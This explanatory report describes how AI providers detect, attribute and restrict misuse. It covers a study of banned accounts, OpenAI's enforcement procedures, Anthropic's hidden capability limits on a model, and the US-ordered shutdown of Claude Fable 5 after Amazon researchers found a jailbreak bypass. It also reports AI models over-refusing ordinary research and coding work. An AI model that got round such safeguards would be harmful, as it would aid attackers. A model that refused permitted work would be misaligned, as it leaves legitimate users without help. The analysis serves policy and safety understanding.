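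Anthropic numbers the groups it tracks, using the prefix GTG for "Generative Threat Group". This lets it collect evidence about a group for months without claiming to know who its members are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several, including GTG-20006, which attacked Ukrainian and European governments. Anthropic found its evidence consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The evidence included a Russian-speaking operator with a recognisable online name, the choice of targets, and a method of reaching hotel guests that Microsoft had described in a July 2026 report. The attribution is reasonable, but it relies partly on other people's attributions and could be wrong if they are.

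Anthropic concluded that the members of GTG-10007 spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha. It identified two as undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. Even this much detail would not prove who, if anyone, gave them orders.

Investigators used to suspect a government when an attack was skilful and hit many targets at once, because few others had the staff. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable guide to who is behind an operation, since a lone hacktivist and a state espionage team can both use AI to run campaigns that until recently would have needed many specialists.

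Stolen API keys make misuse even harder to detect and trace. A French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties in 2026 ran the whole campaign on stolen keys and blended into the owners' normal traffic. Suspending the accounts used in the attacks would have cut off the victims of the theft. A provider has to notice that an account's behavior has changed and then ask the customer about it.

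A provider can close an account for breaking the rules without knowing who is behind it. Identifying the people responsible helps the provider find the same people's other accounts, warn their targets, and help the police investigate. But outsiders have to take most attributions on trust, because the provider cannot publish the evidence without exposing private data or teaching abusers what to hide. It therefore makes sense to require much stronger evidence for publicly accusing a company or a government than for closing an account.

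### A study of 832 banned accounts

The most detailed public figures on what these investigations find come from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's threat investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of the techniques attackers use.

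The researchers found that 560 of the accounts, or 67%, had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement, which means working from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. These 54 were among the most dangerous, with an average risk score of 56 out of 100, compared with 47 for the whole group. The score adds ratings of how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm was done or possible. They added the ratings instead of multiplying them so that someone who builds working malware still gets a high score when nobody has found a victim yet.

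The 67% covers only people whom Anthropic had already caught breaking its rules on cyber misuse, so it isn't the share of all Claude users who write malware. It isn't a rate for all banned accounts either. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) calls the 832 accounts "just a subset" of those it banned in that period, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail to assess their techniques. That probably favours people who used Claude a lot and left plenty of evidence. Nobody knows what the abusers whom Anthropic missed were doing.

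The same caution applies to the study's most alarming result, that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for more of the work inside networks. But they acknowledge that part of the rise may come from Anthropic getting better at spotting dangerous accounts, which would increase their share even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

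The study's lessons for detection depend less on how representative the accounts are. A person's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score. A spying campaign that Anthropic had stopped in November 2025 got the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because the attackers had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages with little human help. A detector that counted suspicious techniques would have ranked it in the middle. Anthropic has since been updating its classifiers to look for the techniques that go with high risk scores, and is developing ways to detect this kind of automation.

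### What providers cannot see

A provider can't compare requests it hasn't kept. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's real-time checks can therefore miss harm spread over several interactions when a customer has zero data retention. Since June 2026 Anthropic has generally kept requests to its strongest models for 30 days, even for business customers that previously had nothing stored. This is long enough to notice hundreds of small variations on one prompt or a busy hacking campaign. Anthropic then deletes the data unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it, so an abuser who works slowly over many months may still leave little to compare.

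OpenAI has tried to avoid this choice with a system it calls Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps the data, or holds the encryption keys to it, while automated systems look for patterns across interactions. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of a problem, and its staff cannot read the content even after a flag. This protects a hospital's privacy much better, but unless the customer chooses to share the conversations, it removes the human check that raised the share of correct flags from 15% to 90% in the invented example. OpenAI reserves the right to keep and review flagged content from particular customers, after telling them in writing, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

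Anthropic's version for large customers, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, sends the warnings to the customer's own staff. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that regulated industries wanted reviewers who were already cleared to see the data. A bank's security team can find out with one phone call whether an employee was authorised to test a system, which no reviewer at Anthropic could do. This suits a bank dealing with one rogue employee or a stolen key, but it is much less useful when the people receiving the warnings are the ones misusing the model.

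Keeping the data doesn't solve the problem of tasks split into harmless-looking parts, either. Brown and colleagues' 2026 cross-account monitor depends on the parts being similar enough to be grouped together, and the researchers acknowledge that someone who works hard to disguise a task can still complete some of it.

Providers also see only what people do on their own services. In the 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues, the attacker ran the weaker model on a private machine and used the stronger, hosted model only for the hard parts. The hosted model's provider received some questions about biology, while the plan connecting them and the finished answer stayed on the attacker's machine. Anthropic shares technical clues with other AI companies and cloud providers, which helps when an abuser moves between services that keep logs.

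## Choosing a restriction and applying it

Once a provider suspects an account, it has to decide how much access to take away. In the invented example above, the detector flagged 5,895 accounts, of which 900 belonged to abusers. If the provider delays one answer to each flagged account by ten seconds while it runs another check, the 4,995 innocent customers wait a total of about 14 hours. If it closes the accounts, they all lose the service. A weak suspicion can justify a delay but not a ban, and providers use several restrictions between the two.

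These steps run roughly from mild to severe, but the order depends on whether one counts the harm to a single person or to everyone affected. A permanent ban is worse for one student than losing one model for a week. But if 10,000 people use the same app, removing the model from the app for a week probably does more harm than banning the one student who caused the trouble.

### From a delayed answer to a banned organisation

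The mildest step is to delay the answer. OpenAI calls this an "initial, lower-consequence intervention" and suggests that apps show a loading spinner during the wait. A delay suits cases where the suspicion is weak but even half an answer could be dangerous, because the user sees nothing until the check is over. It disrupts anything that depends on quick replies, such as a spoken conversation. It can also affect harmless requests. During the rollout of GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that an account that made many risky requests about biology or hacking could temporarily face extra checks on everything it asked. Activity in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could slow down the same person's ChatGPT.

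Refusing a request is appropriate when the answer would be dangerous whoever received it, because the provider doesn't need to know anything about the user. An honest user loses one answer, although an AI agent may have to stop halfway through a long job. An abuser can reword the request and try again. To make retrying more expensive, Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before the model has written anything, including those about dangerous biology. As of September 2026, it charged only in categories where it measured few mistaken refusals. Refusals for cyber harm were free, presumably because Anthropic got more of them wrong.

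If the danger comes from abilities that only the strongest model has, the provider can pass the request to a weaker one. If the request was actually harmless, this harms the user less than a refusal would, because they still get an answer. But the answer may be worse, and a user who doesn't know about the switch may rely on it too much.

Rate limits are useful against misuse that needs many requests, such as spam or distillation. According to Ansari, Anthropic's standard limits in May 2026 ranged from 50 requests a minute on the lowest tier to 4,000 on the highest. A customer moved from the highest tier to the lowest would need more than three days to send the requests it could previously send in an hour. That would ruin a distillation campaign, but it would also disrupt a busy company's legitimate work. It would not affect the biology student in the earlier example, who sent only 50 requests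 a day.

Asking for identification makes sense when the same request is acceptable from one person and not from another. For example, a security tester may have the owner's permission to break into a network. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how users who lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, over suspicious activity could get it back by verifying their identity. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not suit everyone and planned to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases. That seems fairer to honest people who don't want to identify themselves because a classifier misread their code.

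Withdrawing a single model is appropriate when a user has continued misusing it despite warnings but would be much less dangerous with other models. A homework app that loses its best model can keep running with worse answers for a while, but a product that its developers have tested with only one model may have to close until they adapt it to another.

Closing an account makes sense when the user's aim is the problem, because someone who tries to build malware with one model will probably try again with the next. The provider needs strong evidence, since the person also loses every harmless use of the account.

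Cutting off a whole organisation is appropriate when the organisation is behind the misuse or ignores warnings about its users. Doing so breaks every product the organisation has built on the provider's models, which affects people who may never have heard of the provider.

### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI publishes one procedure for biology and chemistry and another for cybersecurity. They use similar tools in rather different ways.

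The study app faced the biology and chemistry procedure, in which OpenAI warns the organisation and usually gives it seven days before cutting off its access to the model. OpenAI can act faster against one person. When it is highly confident that someone has broken its rules, it blocks that person's end-user identifier, which it currently cannot unblock.

OpenAI can still delay answers to an abuser and stop dangerous ones during the week the organisation has to respond. Customers can have their software collect OpenAI's notices about a particular identifier. According to OpenAI's *Safety*, a reference page for developers, each notice is either a "warning" or a "deactivation", and OpenAI may leave the reason blank.

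For models that it rates "High" or "Critical" for cybersecurity, OpenAI may suspend access first and review the activity during the suspension. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, requests to those models return an error. When the customer sends identifiers for its users, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation. The suspension appears to last seven days, since OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access back "before the 7-day period ends".

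| | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Early response | Delayed answers, then an error and a warning email | Temporary suspension while OpenAI reviews the activity |
| Seven days | Usual time to stop the requests before losing the model | Length of the suspension |
| One identified user | Permanent block after a high-confidence violation | Temporary suspension after human review and warnings |
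| Whole organisation | Loses the model if the requests continue | May lose the models temporarily if it sends no identifiers |

A company that confuses a biology warning with a cybersecurity error could make an expensive mistake. It has about a week to act after a biology warning, but after a cybersecurity error its product may already be offline when that week starts.

OpenAI doesn't explain why its cybersecurity and biology procedures differ, but differences between the fields could justify it. Security professionals write attack code every day for good reasons, and OpenAI says it is still calibrating its cybersecurity checks and may flag legitimate work. A temporary suspension limits the damage from such mistakes. Few people have an innocent reason to keep asking for help with a dangerous pathogen, and one successful misuse could be catastrophic, so a permanent block is easier to defend.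 It would still be harsh on a virologist whose questions the classifiers misread.

Oddly, OpenAI's biology procedure gives a company that sends no identifiers a warning and a week to respond, while the page lists no such week for a person OpenAI has identified. This is reasonable if the evidence against the person is strong, but it means that sending identifiers exposes individual users to a quicker and more lasting penalty in order to protect everyone else.

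OpenAI dates neither page, but the models they mention show roughly when they were written. OpenAI added the biology checks with GPT-5 in 2025. An older copy of that page has sample code for GPT-5.4 mini and lists the same steps, so the procedure has stayed the same through several generations of models. The current copy's sample code uses GPT-6.1 Terra. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI models, compared that model with related ones on October 26, 2026, so the current copy probably dates from about then or later. The cybersecurity page covers GPT-6 Cyber, which also places it in the second half of 2026. OpenAI warns that its criteria may change with new models, so customers should check the current version of each page before relying on it.

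### Cutting off a use

A provider can also block a use without cutting off the user. This makes sense when most people asking are honest, or when the provider can't tell which ones are. The provider doesn't need to identify anyone, but it has to decide where the blocked topic begins and ends, and its mistakes affect everyone who works near that boundary.

Anthropic has refusal categories for cyber harm, biological harm, requests that could help develop competing AI models, requests that ask Claude to reproduce its internal reasoning, and other prohibited uses. The distillation prompts described earlier asked for this kind of reasoning, but a developer might also ask a model to write out its reasoning before the answer to make mistakes easier to find. That developer has to change the prompt, because Anthropic recommends no other model for requests to reproduce reasoning.

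Blocking a topic can also interfere with ordinary work. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a researcher complained of refusals while debugging code, searching for papers and summarising results. The refusal message suggested applying for Trusted Access, which the researcher believed was available only in the United States or hard for individuals to get. One complaint can't show how often this happens, but it shows how a topic block can keep people in a profession from using a tool for their work when exceptions are hard to get.

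Companies that build on a model can also restrict uses, and they often know better than the model's developer what their product is for. OpenAI suggests letting users choose from a fixed list instead of typing freely, or returning approved answers instead of newly written ones. A homework app could let pupils pick a chapter and a type of exercise. It would be hard to get help with a weapon from such an app, but pupils also couldn't ask about whatever was puzzling them.

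Withdrawing a feature removes something the model can do, such as running code, while letting the conversation continue. How well this works depends on who runs the feature. Ansari found that OpenAI offered agents its own isolated environment for running code, while Anthropic, Google and Amazon mostly advised customers to build one. A provider can switch off an environment on its own servers, but if the environment belongs to the customer, the provider can only stop the model from calling it.

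OpenAI also alerts customers when an agent may be moving or reading data or destroying something unintentionally, and it can try to pause the request. The alert shows whether OpenAI registered the block, but it doesn't confirm that the agent stopped. An agent that deletes files may do serious damage in the few seconds before it stops.

### Sending the request to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows the drawbacks of routing requests to another model. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a version that Anthropic offers to vetted partners and runs without some of the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), when a classifier flags a request in the company's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app tells the user. Developers using the API have to set up this fallback themselves, while some of Anthropic's other interfaces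 switch models automatically and don't let customers turn it off.

Anthropic tested the models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 hit a safety refusal in 20.9% of its attempts, and Opus 4.8 took over those tasks. Routing about a fifth of the attempts to the weaker model therefore removed roughly 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8. The classifiers may have intervened on the tasks where the stronger model helps most, although a gap this small could be partly due to chance. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests software engineering in real projects, Fable 5 scored 80% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, so some programmers would hardly notice the safeguards.

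Once a conversation on the API has fallen back to the weaker model, Anthropic may keep sending it there for about an hour. This saves the customer from paying for refusals on every turn, but harmless follow-up questions also go to the weaker model. If that model is too busy, the customer gets the refusal instead.

People can allow for a weaker answer only if they know they are getting one. A week after OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) appeared on February 5, 2026, a paying user reported in *Ask HN (2026)* that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The user turned on the software's logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. OpenAI had a policy of sending suspected hacking requests to GPT-5.2, although the log doesn't show that this was the reason. Notices to users came later. According to the page announcing the policy, they were available in a test version of one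 program and would reach the others within days.

By the time GPT-5.6 arrived, OpenAI let users either wait for the extra check or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. It promised that Codex would not use this control to switch models silently. This is better for users, who know whether a weaker model is good enough for the task.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic went further in June 2026, when it deliberately weakened some of Fable 5's answers without telling users. The restriction covered work on building the most advanced language models, such as the systems used to train them or the design of AI chips. Anthropic disclosed the policy in the 319-page system card published with the model on June 9. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduced the original wording, which described measures that "limit Claude's effectiveness"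 for such requests. For cybersecurity and biology requests, Anthropic already told users when another model had taken over.

This was a different technique from routing. Anthropic later explained that the original safeguard changed the model's abilities while it was running. Early prototypes of the safeguard had made the model fail repeatedly at reasoning, which Anthropic monitored during development.

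Anthropic said it restricted this work partly because the work could speed up AI development as a whole and help rivals build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it was unsure how serious these risks were. Another reason was that its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and a technical block would also stop people who ignored the terms.

In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic gave a separate reason for the secrecy. It argued that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, so Anthropic could launch sooner and interrupt fewer innocent users. Secrecy does have this advantage, because an abuser who gets a poor answer instead of a refusal may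 just blame the model and not realize they should try something else.

The limits still drew fierce objections from people who seldom agree about AI policy, which Goldman (2026) collected in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested it would also hurt people building AI for cancer research.

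Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's, so the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic would gain power over the others. If the aim was to slow AI down, he said, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let others catch up. Anthropic could answer that some of those others might be less careful, but outsiders would have to trust its judgement of its competitors.

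Anthropic estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Nearly all of the affected requests would come from the small group of people who train large models, so the policy could affect a large part of one such person's work in a given week.

The hidden version also did damage that this figure leaves out. A researcher who gets a refusal can complain, rephrase the question or use another company's model, but one who gets a deliberately bad answer may build on it for weeks. Whenever Fable 5 did badly on a machine-learning problem, even people the safeguard never affected would have reason to wonder whether the model had failed or Anthropic had interfered. False alarms would also be very hard to discover, because the policy hides the interference from the person best placed to notice a mistake.

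Anthropic ended the secrecy on June 10, a day after the launch, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It amended the system card on June 11. Flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company kept the restriction and added the national-security argument that Claude should not help adversaries of the United States improve their AI chips. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category.

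Being open about the restrictions had a drawback, as Anthropic had predicted. Its spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Openness is still better than secrecy, because users can report mistakes they can see. Anthropic can also keep some of the benefits of secrecy, because it tells users that a classifier stopped them and in which category, but not exactly what triggered it.

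### What providers document and what they leave vague

Rate limits are the restriction customers can find out about most clearly in advance. Ansari's survey, which drew on providers' documentation as of May 22, 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all published their rate limits in figures and explained the error a customer gets on reaching one. OpenAI also published how much a customer had to spend to reach each paid tier, from $5 to $1,000.

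The four providers documented content filters in different ways. Google let customers set one of five blocking thresholds for each of four kinds of harm, such as harassment, but kept some filters fixed, including the one for child sexual abuse material. Amazon sold an adjustable filter, and OpenAI offered a free classifier that customers could run themselves. Ansari called Anthropic's filtering opaque. Anthropic has since documented its refusal categories and which ones it bills for, but it still doesn't publish which model takes over from which for each category.

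The documentation is thinner on suspension. Ansari found that all four providers only partly covered the survey's "off-switch" category, which ranges from slowing a customer down to shutting off a model. Anthropic's usage policy sets out an escalation from throttling to suspension to termination. OpenAI's two procedures are unusually detailed, but they still refer to "high thresholds" and "defined thresholds" without giving numbers. The scope of an identifier block is also unclear, because OpenAI's biology page describes it first as a complete loss of access to its models and then as an error on all future GPT-5 requests.

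OpenAI has sometimes become less specific about its restrictions. Its earlier help page explained what could trigger extra checks on a whole account, that new risky activity could prolong them, and that the user could choose a weaker model. A later version, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, covers more products but drops all three explanations. The rules may have changed too often to be worth describing, but a user whose account suddenly slows down now gets less explanation.

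In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer described being warned for cyber abuse while building ordinary business software. The developer appealed and explained the project, but the reply did not identify the prompt, the rule or what to avoid in future. Such software normally includes login systems, data exports and administrative tools, so the developer could not simply "stop doing it".

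Providers have a good reason to keep exact thresholds secret, since a published number would tell abusers how many dangerous requests they could safely send. But providers could publish how long a suspension lasts, which models it covers and whether a person has looked at the case without helping anyone evade detection. Customers need this information to plan for a suspension.

But better documentation wouldn't make the controls stronger. Ansari's conclusion that they work best against less skilled users is based on ratings of 20 mechanisms, some of which are for monitoring and verification rather than enforcement. Thirteen were rated adequate against users with few resources, six against those with moderate resources, and only three against the best-equipped, such as intelligence services. These are one researcher's judgements, although a second rater broadly agreed with a sample of the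 separate ratings of how ready the mechanisms were for use. A determined abuser may respond to each restriction by opening another account.

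## Withdrawing a whole model

When the problem is the model itself, for example because anyone can get past its safeguards, banning individual abusers doesn't help much, but the provider can take the model offline for everyone. This was easy with Tay and Galactica because hardly anyone depended on them. It was much harder in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release.

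### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on June 9. Fable 5 went to the general public. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own software.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way to make Fable 5 do security work that its safeguards were supposed to block. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon told Anthropic, and that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies'.

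A source at Anthropic told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone, while Anthropic's other models stayed available.

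### Why Americans lost access too

The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it had to either break the order or suspend everyone. Criminal and civil penalties discouraged it from breaking the order.

The government may have wanted this result. A US official told Axios, for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline. According to the official, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

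Anthropic could not have kept the models running for Americans even if Lutnick had wanted it to. API keys and end-user identifiers don't show anyone's citizenship. Blocking foreign companies would not have been enough, because American companies also employ foreigners. Anthropic checks some users' passports and other IDs, but it would have needed such records for every user before June 12.

After the shutdown, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls that establish their users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Such controls would make a future order of this kind less disruptive, but they would also mean collecting identity documents from a huge number of people, nearly all of them harmless, to prepare for an order that might never come. A provider could reasonably prefer to accept an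 occasional shutdown.

Anthropic could withdraw access selectively when the government named an organisation instead of a nationality. Some weeks before the launch, officials had asked it to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to an earlier Mythos model, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so quickly. This was easy because Anthropic had approved each organisation in Project Glasswing individually.

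### The dispute over the bypass

The government argued that only Fable 5's guardrails kept the public from the abilities of Mythos, and that someone had found a way past them. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave this account the day after the shutdown. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly". He considered a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon serious almost by definition. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models didn't pose the same threat because they fell short of the standard Mythos had set.

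Anthropic objected that this bypass unlocked very little. The company said the bypass amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a certain codebase and fix any flaws, and that the flaws the model found were minor and already known. In later tests, Anthropic found that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

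Anthropic also argued that no provider can make a model immune to such tricks. It therefore tries to keep bypasses narrow or hard to find, and to catch people who use them. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small bypass exposes only this safety margin and not the dangerous requests beyond it. Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as a small bypass of this kind. A bypass that unlocked a whole class of dangerous abilities would be far more serious, and nobody had found one for Fable 5.

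Anthropic and the government were partly answering different questions. Anthropic looked at what the bypass had produced, while the government worried about what else the same bypass might get from a much stronger model. If a weaker model gives the same answer, that settles only the first question. The second is also harder to settle with evidence, because someone can always imagine another request that nobody has tried.

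The published evidence supports Anthropic's position more than the government's. Anthropic had a great deal to lose, which is a reason for caution about its own tests, but others agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, a security company, and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders later made a similar point in an open letter. The government published no assessment. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the model's risks. When pressed on whether his bureau had done this analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body.

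The accounts also differ on how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came without any earlier sign that the government considered Fable 5 a threat. Officials told Axios that they had spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, and a White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Most of this comes from anonymous sources with a stake in the dispute, but Anthropic said in its statement that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. That would have made the problem hard to fix in an afternoon.

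Trust between the two was already low. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a quarrel over military uses of its models, although Sacks denied any connection. In Project Glasswing, the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a further concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised this when discussing the bypass.

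### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by that Sunday, but restoring the models took far longer than switching them off. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the company first wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the National Security Agency told it the changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic made more.

Mythos 5 came back first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a June 26 letter in which Lutnick allowed named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff to use it. The government could allow this because it knew who would have access, which it could not know for Fable 5's public users. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

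On June 30 the department dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown. It has a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. But the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

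Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The draft scale considers how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first measure. If both sides had agreed on such a scale before June, they would at least have had a common measure to use in their dispute.

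The terms in Lutnick's letter were similar. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* lists detecting security risks, coordinating on future models, reporting malicious activity, and limiting Mythos 5 to approved US organisations. The think tank objects that the two sides negotiated the terms privately, so other companies can't learn from the case what would get their own models suspended. In early July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold while the company talked to officials every day about its release.

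### What the shutdown cost customers

Fable 5 was withdrawn after being available for hardly longer than Galactica. But customers who already use a provider's older models can come to depend on a new one very quickly, because moving a product to Fable 5 could be as simple as changing the model's name in each request.

Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, was one of the customers that moved quickly. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It sued the US government on June 23, and Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes its complaint that it had "lost the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously". Legion called the harm existential, but three days is a short time to become that dependent on a model, and it could still use Opus 4.8. Its competitors abroad had also lost Fable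 5, so the damage probably came mainly from interrupted work.

The shutdown may also have made some people less safe. Project Glasswing's members were using Mythos to fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. For two weeks they had to do without the newest version, while attackers could go on using whatever tools they had.

The interruption harmed customers who had done nothing wrong and could not have prevented it. They can prepare by testing their products with a second model, preferably from another provider, since an order might cover everything one company offers. Someone running an open-weight model on their own machine wouldn't face such an interruption.

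### Continuity and repeatable research

Withdrawing a model also takes it away from the people who study it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), a survey of technical questions relevant to AI policy, raises the conflict between restricting a model and keeping it available for continuity and reproducible research. Researchers can repeat an experiment on a hosted model only while the provider serves the same version.

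Suppose a university group had measured Fable 5's coding skills on June 11. Another group checking the result would have had to wait until July, and would then have tested the model behind a different classifier. At launch, safety refusals were already sending some of Fable 5's coding work to Opus 4.8. If the new classifier sends more of it there, the second group would get a lower score even though the model's weights are the same, and might wrongly conclude that the first group made a mistake.

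Safety research has the greatest need for the old version. To judge independently whether Amazon's bypass was serious, someone has to try it on Fable 5 as it was before the fix. CAISI could do this, but most researchers could not.

A provider can ease the conflict by keeping a withdrawn version running for a small group of approved researchers, as the government did when it let named organisations return to Mythos 5 first. This would cost money, and each person with access adds some risk that the dangerous abilities leak out. It also favours established institutions, as the vetting programmes for security work do. The risk seems worth taking for a model with a narrow flaw, but giving up the experiments is much more sensible if the model could help someone start a pandemic. In either case, providers can at least announce when they change a model's classifiers, so researchers know that scores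 from before and after the change aren't comparable.

### What American law allows

The United States had no law written for switching off a commercial AI model, so the Commerce Department used export controls. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Kessler told Congress that such a letter doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. This lets the government act within a day, but fewer people get the chance to notice a mistake.

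The letter's legality is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as sending it to that person's home country. But the rules require a "release" of the technology, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access alone isn't a release. The letter also restricted foreigners from every country, though the rule it relied on concerns military intelligence in only a few, including China and Russia.

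The government's best answer is probably that access does transfer some of the technology, because it makes distillation possible. The essay's counterargument is that the same rules exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though skilled people can work backwards from it to the original program. No court has decided the question, because Legion dropped its lawsuit after the government lifted the controls (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

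Anthropic's statement supports the government being able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for much the same things in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same ability, what the developer would have to do to regain access, and who would decide.

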